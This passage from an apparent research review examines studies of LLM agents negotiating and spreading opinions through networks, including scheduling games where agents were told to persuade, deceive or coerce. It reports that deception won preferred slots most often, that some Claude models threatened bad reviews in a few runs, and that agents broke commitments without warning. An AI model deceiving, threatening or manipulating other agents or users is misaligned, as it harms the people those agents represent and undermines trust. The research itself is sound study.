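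Instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce all raised that figure, but they also led to many failed negotiations. The table's last column gives the highest average score consistent with the other two columns, assuming every remaining negotiation ended with an acceptable slot.

| Instruction | Preferred slot | No deal | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
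| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

If a preferred slot scores 1 and an acceptable slot scores 0.5, an agent using persuasion would average 0.363 × 1 + 0.288 × 0.5 = 0.51. An agent that negotiated fairly and always got at least an acceptable slot would also average 0.51, since 0.027 × 1 + 0.973 × 0.5 = 0.51. Persuasion could therefore win the preferred slot thirteen times as often as fair negotiation without raising the average score. The measured effects fit this calculation, as persuasion changed the average by close to zero and deception raised it by 0.29.

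The failures usually involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the listener. It tended to offer a compromise, which the persuader turned down. Persuasion lowered the average score in five of the six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised it in seven of the twelve pairings with Gemma 4 31B or GPT-5.4 mini. As in the money game, the result depended heavily on the listener. Here, though, the persuader could have avoided many of the failures by accepting the compromise.

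The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments, because an agent told to negotiate fairly will probably propose a compromise, whereas one told to win its preferred slot will probably hold out for it. To measure what the arguments add, researchers would need a third agent that insists on its preferred slot without giving reasons. The persuading agents may also have made false claims, as agents told to persuade without fabricating often did in the study's other settings.

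Deception may have worked best because a listener usually can't check another user's calendar. A false claim that a slot is impossible gives the listener a reason to concede, whereas it has reason to distrust an agent that threatens it. Coercion's high failure rate may be partly due to a shorter limit in those negotiations, which was eight turns instead of twelve. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made threats in only 21 of about 4,500 runs across the whole study, always in scheduling, where they threatened to give the other agent a bad review or report.

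### Fairness appeals and threats without instructions

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) counted the fairness appeals and threats that agents made in a game without being told to use either. Two agents draw on a shared pool of resources, such as wood and stone, to complete private projects. Each sends up to five messages, then chooses what to take without seeing the other's choice. If their combined requests for any resource exceed what the pool contains, both get nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games.

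Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the messages. To count as a fairness appeal, a message had to use the idea of fairness, balance or an equal split to support a plan. A threat had to use the prospect of bad consequences to pressure the other agent, so a neutral warning about taking too much didn't count. The table shows the percentage of rounds with each label.

| Outcome of the round | Fairness appeal | Threat |
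|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Best possible joint result | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| Worse than the best | 23.6 | 2.8 |
| Took too much, so both got nothing | 23.3 | 4.2 |

The labels agreed fairly well with human judgments, with a kappa of 0.66 for fairness and 0.79 for threats. But the check covered only 40 rounds, and humans marked a threat in just two of them, so the kappa for threats is very uncertain.

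Both tactics were more common in rounds that went badly, but they didn't necessarily cause the bad results. Agents with conflicting goals have more reason to argue about fairness and are also more likely to take too much. But an appeal to fairness can do harm if it leads agents to split everything equally. Suppose there are ten units of stone. One agent needs six for a project worth 60 points, and the other needs four for a project worth 40. They earn 100 points in total if they take six and four, but only 40 if they take five each.

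Agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and almost half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. When the researchers showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects from the start, wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds, but the agents didn't reach the best joint result more often. They had apparently been splitting equally partly because they didn't know what each other needed.

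Even when the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63 per cent of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18 per cent for pairs that couldn't. But in 42 per cent of the rounds where the agents took too much, at least one had broken a commitment without warning. This would look like deception to the other agent, but the private reasoning often suggested a simpler explanation, in which the agent worked out a new plan from scratch and never mentioned the split it had proposed. In other cases, an agent noticed a more rewarding option and dropped the agreement.

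### Separating the offer from its wording

In ordinary bargaining, a friendly message may come with a better offer, which makes it hard to tell whether the tone or the offer persuaded the listener. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a test that separates binding offers from messages, so researchers can calculate each side's gain without interpreting the text.

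*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called TERMS-Bench, in which an agent bargains over a price with a computer program. The program uses formulas to decide whether to accept, walk away or make an offer, and at what price. GPT-5.2 then writes the message that goes with the decision. In some versions of the test, the tone of the message reflects the program's hidden attitude, which may be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, while in others the tone reveals little about it.

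The researchers scored thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the share of the available gain that each captured. For example, if a seller will accept as little as $40 and a buyer will pay up to $60, there is $20 to divide. A buyer that gets a price of $46 captures $14 of it, for a score of 0.7.

All thirteen models scored lower when the tone was informative, even though such a tone should help the agent by giving clues about how far the other side will go. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, or from about 18 cents to $1.26 in the example. For four of the models, the loss was within the margin of error. The researchers attribute the lower scores to agents conceding too much in response to friendly messages and bargaining less stably in response to messages that applied pressure.

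Having a reference price seemed to reduce this problem. When the researchers repeated the test with real products and price histories from Amazon, the loss from an informative tone shrank for all eleven models they compared. These tests show how wording affects an agent as a listener, but not how well the agent persuades, because the program responds to the agent's offers and concessions, not its arguments.

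The results also suggest caution in applying the MIT competition's findings on warmth to newer models. GPT-4o mini, which ran every agent in that competition, closed only 52 per cent of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench, while each of the other twelve models closed more than 95 per cent. If newer models seldom miss a deal that both sides could accept, there are fewer failures for warmth to prevent. Newer models still sometimes failed to agree in the scheduling tests, but usually because one agent refused a compromise.

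## Simulations of opinion spreading through networks of agents

Researchers also simulate discussions of questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a city should ban private cars from its centre. The groups of agents are often larger than in a debate or negotiation, and each agent may hear only from its neighbours in a network.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen published a formula for how opinions change in a group. Each agent's next opinion mixes its own starting opinion with its neighbours' current ones:

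$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\,x_i(0) + (1 - s_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $s_i$ is its stubbornness, from 0 to 1. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much agent $i$ attends to neighbour $j$, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If no agent is stubborn, every agent averages its neighbours' opinions, and the formula becomes the older DeGroot model.

Suppose three agents discuss the car ban, with 0 meaning complete opposition and 1 complete support. Agent A starts at 1 and has a stubbornness of 1, so its opinion never changes. B starts at 0.5 and C at 0. Both have a stubbornness of 0.5 and give equal weight to the other two agents' opinions. After one round, C's opinion is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.38.

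| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Settled | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A pulls the others towards its opinion without fully converting them. If B and C had no stubbornness, both would eventually reach 1, because A would be the only agent holding on to its starting opinion.

The formula has no term for rhetoric, but it can represent a more persuasive agent by giving that agent more weight. If C gave A 80 per cent of its attention instead of 50, C would settle at 0.46 instead of 0.40. Lowering C's stubbornness from 0.5 to 0.2 would move it to 0.67. With these numbers, the listener's stubbornness matters more than how persuasive the speaker is, much as the holder mattered more than the requester in the money game.

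### How well the formula fits language models

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of the formula to groups of four to eight agents. This version also gives some weight to the agent's own current opinion. The six models tested included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. In each of ten rounds, the agents stated how probable they thought each answer was. The formula accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in these beliefs, depending on the model and the set of questions. When fitted to only the first seven rounds, it accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in the last three.

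The fit is impressive for such a simple formula, but the test was fairly easy. Beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so predicting no change after the seventh might also have worked well. The prompts also specified how readily agents should change their minds, which is close to setting the stubbornness value in the formula directly. The questions had correct answers, so the results may not carry over to matters of opinion.

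Results on matters of opinion are more mixed. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that groups of five agents largely followed the formula, with DeepSeek V3 fitting best and Mistral Large worst. But the prompt for this test invited agents to consider their initial beliefs, so the prompt again accounts for part of the result. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), opinions on nuclear energy changed more abruptly than the formula predicted. The formula also fits poorly for groups that follow a wrong majority, because their accuracy fell suddenly once adversaries outnumbered honest peers.

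### The model's own leaning

A larger problem is that the formula leaves out the views a model brings from its training. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents usually reached a consensus, but simple averaging correctly predicted whether it would be for, against or neutral only 32 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Groups that started strongly in favour of Bitcoin could still end up against it, while discussions of veganism drifted towards support.

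Averaging did predict how quickly the agents would agree. Better-connected networks converged faster, and disagreement halved in close to the time the theory predicted. But in these experiments, the model's own leaning largely determined which opinion the agents settled on.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) adds this leaning to the formula as a constant pull towards an opinion $b$, which depends on the model and topic. Even a weak pull can eventually determine the group's opinion. Suppose that every agent starts at 0.8 and has no stubbornness, and that each round gives 90 per cent of the weight to the group and 10 per cent to a built-in leaning of 0.3. Averaging alone would leave the group at 0.8. With the pull, it falls to 0.47 after ten rounds and eventually reaches 0.3, although no agent argued for that position. In tests with Qwen,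 Llama and Gemma models, adding the pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent.

*Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* found that two agents typically moved towards a particular opinion on each topic, usually after the first round of discussion. But Grok's agents did not get much closer to each other.

Newer models also distort the opinions they pass on. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used a formula to update each agent's belief and tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Claude exaggerated mainly negative ones, and Llama shifted everything downwards. When agents only averaged the opinions they heard, lopsided distortions built up until the group confidently agreed on the wrong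 opinion. Anchoring agents to their starting opinions kept the error small, so some resistance to changing opinions can protect a group from these distortions.

Agents can drift toward one side of a topic on their own, which makes it harder to measure the influence of a committed minority. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, ran groups of 50 Llama 3.2 agents on a scale from −2 to 2. Up to ten agents stayed fixed at 2, while the rest started between −1 and 1 and could move one step per round. With ten fixed agents, the others moved up by an average of 1.49 to 1.92 points, depending on the topic, compared with the 0.47 predicted by the Friedkin-Johnsen formula. However, on three of the four topics, the agents moved up by 0.66 to 0.78 points with no fixed agents. The researchers also set the formula's stubbornness value at 0.5 instead of fitting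 it to the data, and a lower value would have predicted a larger shift.

The other agents' explanations also became more like those of the fixed agents, even when their opinions had moved only moderately. The similarity measure compared the overall meaning of the texts, so the increase could reflect shared arguments or vocabulary and doesn't identify any particular tactic.

### One persuader or two opposed

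The largest study that combines networks with labelled tactics is *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*. Each run used one of 55 policy statements, such as one that cities should ban private cars from their centres. All the agents in a run used the same model, which was GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers took five networks of 18 to 42 accounts from Twitter, keeping only the pattern of who followed whom. In one setup, a single persuader argued for the statement. The other setup added a second persuader who argued against it. The researchers ran every combination twice, for a total of 4,400 runs.

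Each run lasted ten rounds. The persuaders acted first, and then the listeners read a feed of up to ten posts with replies. Listeners could post, comment, repost, like, follow another agent or do nothing. The researchers then measured each listener's belief with the seven-option question described earlier. The score is a probability-weighted average of the options, from 0 (strongly disagree) through 0.5 (neutral) to 1 (strongly agree). Before the runs, the researchers asked each model the same question with no role or feed, to find its prior view.

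With one persuader, listeners' opinions generally moved towards its position. Among GPT-4o listeners, 53.4 per cent had opinions that rose by at least 0.1 and ended in favour of the statement. This setup favoured the persuader because no listener was instructed to disagree. Even the listeners furthest from the persuader in the network were described as having no strong opinion yet.

With two persuaders, average opinions ended much closer to the model's prior view. For all four models, opinions on climate and economic policy ended higher, and opinions on cultural norms ended lower. In a small follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the researchers reversed the statement but kept the same network and persuaders. With two persuaders, average opinions then moved in the opposite direction for both models, which suggests that the statement's content mattered more than the persuaders' positions in the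 network.

Competition also made opinions less steady. The researchers classified 57.8 per cent of GPT-4o listeners as being in a "tug of war", about three times the share when there was only one persuader. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 69.6 per cent.

The definition is milder than the label suggests. It covers any listener that starts near neutral, changes direction at least twice and moves by a total of at least 0.1, with no single step making up half of that total. A listener that went from 0.50 to 0.54, 0.49 and 0.52, and then stayed there, would qualify without ever leaving the neutral range. In the two-persuader setup, listeners' starting opinions also depended on how close they were to each persuader. More of them started near neutral as a result, so some of the threefold rise comes from the design.

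### Dense and sparse networks

One of the five networks had 65 per cent of all possible links, while the other four had 10 to 26 per cent. The table shows the percentage of listeners whose support for the statement rose by at least 0.1.

| Model | One persuader: dense | One persuader: sparser | Two persuaders: dense | Two persuaders: sparser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 73.9 | 64.4 | 48.7 |
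| GPT-4.1 | 36.8 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4 | 70.2 | 48.6 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 |

In denser networks, agents' opinions moved less towards a lone persuader, but more towards the statement's supporter when there was also an opponent. The researchers suggest that dense connections let other agents' messages drown out a lone persuader, but reinforce whichever side takes the lead when there are two.

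The first result may simply reflect the listeners' starting opinions. In the dense network, nearly all listeners facing one persuader started out somewhat or strongly in agreement. GPT-4o listeners tended to level off around "somewhat agree", so those that started there had little room to rise. With only one dense network, the study also can't separate the effect of density from that of the network's other features. Testing several dense networks with randomly assigned starting opinions would help with both problems.

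### Direct and relayed messages

A listener may see a persuader's post directly, or see its argument after another listener has reposted or reworded it. *Belief Cascades* estimates how much a listener's score changes in a round for each extra message of either kind. With two persuaders, each direct message from the supporter was associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055, depending on the model, and each one from the opponent with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. Each effect is tiny, but listeners saw about 50 direct messages from each side, so the effects add up to roughly a fifth to a third of the scale.

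Relayed messages usually had a smaller association than direct ones. Over a whole run, relays of the opponent's position were associated with a total fall of 0.015 to 0.053. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, each relayed message from the opponent's side was associated with about as large a fall as a direct one. An agent that nobody told to persuade may therefore still spread a persuader's influence, and monitoring only the designated persuader could miss this spread.

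These figures are associations because the experimenters did not randomize which posts each listener saw. A listener already warming to a persuader may follow it or reply to it, and so see more of its posts. A listener's position in the network also affected both its starting opinion and its feed. In addition, the study counted a relay only if the agent passing it on sided with that persuader at the time. A listener that saw many relays was therefore also surrounded by agents that agreed with the persuader, and may have been responding to their other posts.

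The researchers checked the estimates by controlling for the listener, round, network, topic and previous opinion. With two persuaders, the direct associations kept the same sign for every model. The relayed associations were less stable. For the opponent's side, they disappeared after controls for network and topic, then returned after a control for previous opinion. Randomly hiding some posts or relays from some listeners would give much stronger evidence of causation.

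With one persuader, the estimated effect of each extra message was close to zero, although many listeners had moved towards the persuader. The estimate compares listeners who saw more messages with those who saw fewer, so it would be small if the first few posts caused most of the movement and later ones added little.

### Planned tactics and unannounced changes

Before acting, each persuader wrote a plan. GPT-5 mini labelled which of Cialdini's six principles appeared in each plan and the resulting message, and human reviewers accepted 87.3 per cent of its decisions about the messages. Only 72.7 per cent of the principles in a plan also appeared in the message. The largest gap was for social proof, which appeared in 84.8 per cent of plans but only 49.6 per cent of messages. Commitment appeared in 90.2 per cent of plans and 74.7 per cent of messages. The persuaders did not make up for the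 missing tactics with likes, reposts or follows.

Counting tactics in plans would therefore overstate how many tactics listeners read. An agent may plan to mention public support but have no room for it in a short post, or no support to cite, so the gap between plans and posts doesn't show that persuaders were hiding their methods.

The choice of tactic also depended heavily on the topic. Persuaders running GPT models appealed to authority in 81 per cent of messages about technology policy but only 7 per cent of those about cultural norms, where they mostly used liking and commitment. In the GPT runs, liking was associated with success when there was one persuader and with failure when there were two. The study's links between tactics and success are hard to interpret because persuaders succeeded more easily on some topics than others. A tactic may look effective because persuaders used it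 on topics where the model already leaned towards their position.

Only 0.18 per cent of listeners' messages announced a reversal of opinion, and 12.4 per cent softened an earlier position. But in the second and third rounds, 94 per cent of their messages shared at least one of Cialdini's principles with a persuader's earlier message. The 0.18 per cent figure counts messages, so it can't be compared directly with the share of listeners who changed. Still, if half the listeners had each announced a reversal once in ten messages, the rate would have been 5 per cent. A reader of the posts alone would have missed most of the changes in opinion that the probe detected.

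### The Ship of Theseus debates

Researchers in Pisa simulated discussions about the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its crew has replaced every part. They chose it because it has no accepted answer that a model could recall. The 140 agents ran either Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B and started at different points on a seven-point opinion scale. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers drew 140 random pairs. One agent in each pair argued for its opinion, and the other could move one step on the scale.

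The populations converged, usually on agreement with the statement they were discussing. Mistral agents came to agree that the ship was the same when given that statement, and that it was different when given the opposite one, so their agreement followed the wording rather than a view about ships. In one version of the results, however, Llama agents mostly ended in mild disagreement with the statement that the ship was different.

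In an early preprint, Cau and colleagues attributed the convergence to agreeableness and sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with whoever is addressing it. The abstract of their later conference manuscript still refers to the agents' "complacency". In the journal article *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, however, Cau and Pansanella (2025) reject sycophancy as the explanation and conclude that agents selectively accept opinions that are more favourable to the statement than their own.

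The journal's explanation, that agents tend to agree with the statement under discussion, is the better one because the acceptance rates support it. In the manuscript, Mistral agents accepted an argument more than 60 per cent of the time when the speaker was more favourable to the statement than they were, but as little as 20 per cent of the time when the speaker was less favourable. An agent that simply tended to agree with its partner would have accepted both kinds of argument. Agreeing with the statement is still a bias, but more towards the prompt than towards the other agent. Llama's acceptance rates were more even, so the explanation fits Mistral better.

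The journal article also reports that agents often produced fallacies and changed their opinions in response to them. The manuscript's classifier found fallacies in 16 to 27 per cent of speakers' statements. The preprint's figure was almost half for fallacies of relevance alone, so the rate is uncertain. Llama listeners changed their opinion after 65 to 79 per cent of fallacious statements, and Mistral listeners after 54 to 61 per cent.

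These percentages show that agents could still be persuaded by arguments containing fallacies, but not that fallacies worked better than sound arguments. The manuscript gives no comparable rate for statements without fallacies, and Mistral agents already accepted most arguments from more favourable speakers. A small automatic classifier assigned the labels, so some may be wrong. Both models are now very old, and no comparable result exists for the leading models of late 2026.

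### Roles, networks and specialist models

Researchers often give agents different roles, hoping to make a group more varied. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a system called CoevolveSim. Across 1,280 simulations, agents discussed 20 statements about medical treatments. In each round, an agent saw a summary of its neighbours' beliefs and updated its own beliefs.

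Assigning social roles and changing the network affected how individual agents revised their beliefs, but had little effect on the group's consensus. Adding models with extra training in the field more than doubled the shift in consensus. Telling an agent to play an expert is therefore a poor substitute for using a model with different knowledge. The study doesn't test credibility appeals, because agents saw summaries of beliefs instead of one another's arguments.

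The weak effect of network structure in CoevolveSim is consistent with the results of Yazici and colleagues, who found that network structure affected how quickly agents agreed more than what they agreed on. It is less consistent with the large differences between dense and sparse networks in *Belief Cascades*, although starting opinions may explain some of those differences. CoevolveSim compared only two structures, and its medical statements are closer to questions of fact than most policy disputes are.

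Agents don't always converge. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* describes groups that became polarised when agents could choose whether to contact existing connections or strangers. Agents that choose their contacts may hear mostly from those that already agree with them, whereas random pairing in the Ship of Theseus debates exposed every agent to the whole range of opinion.
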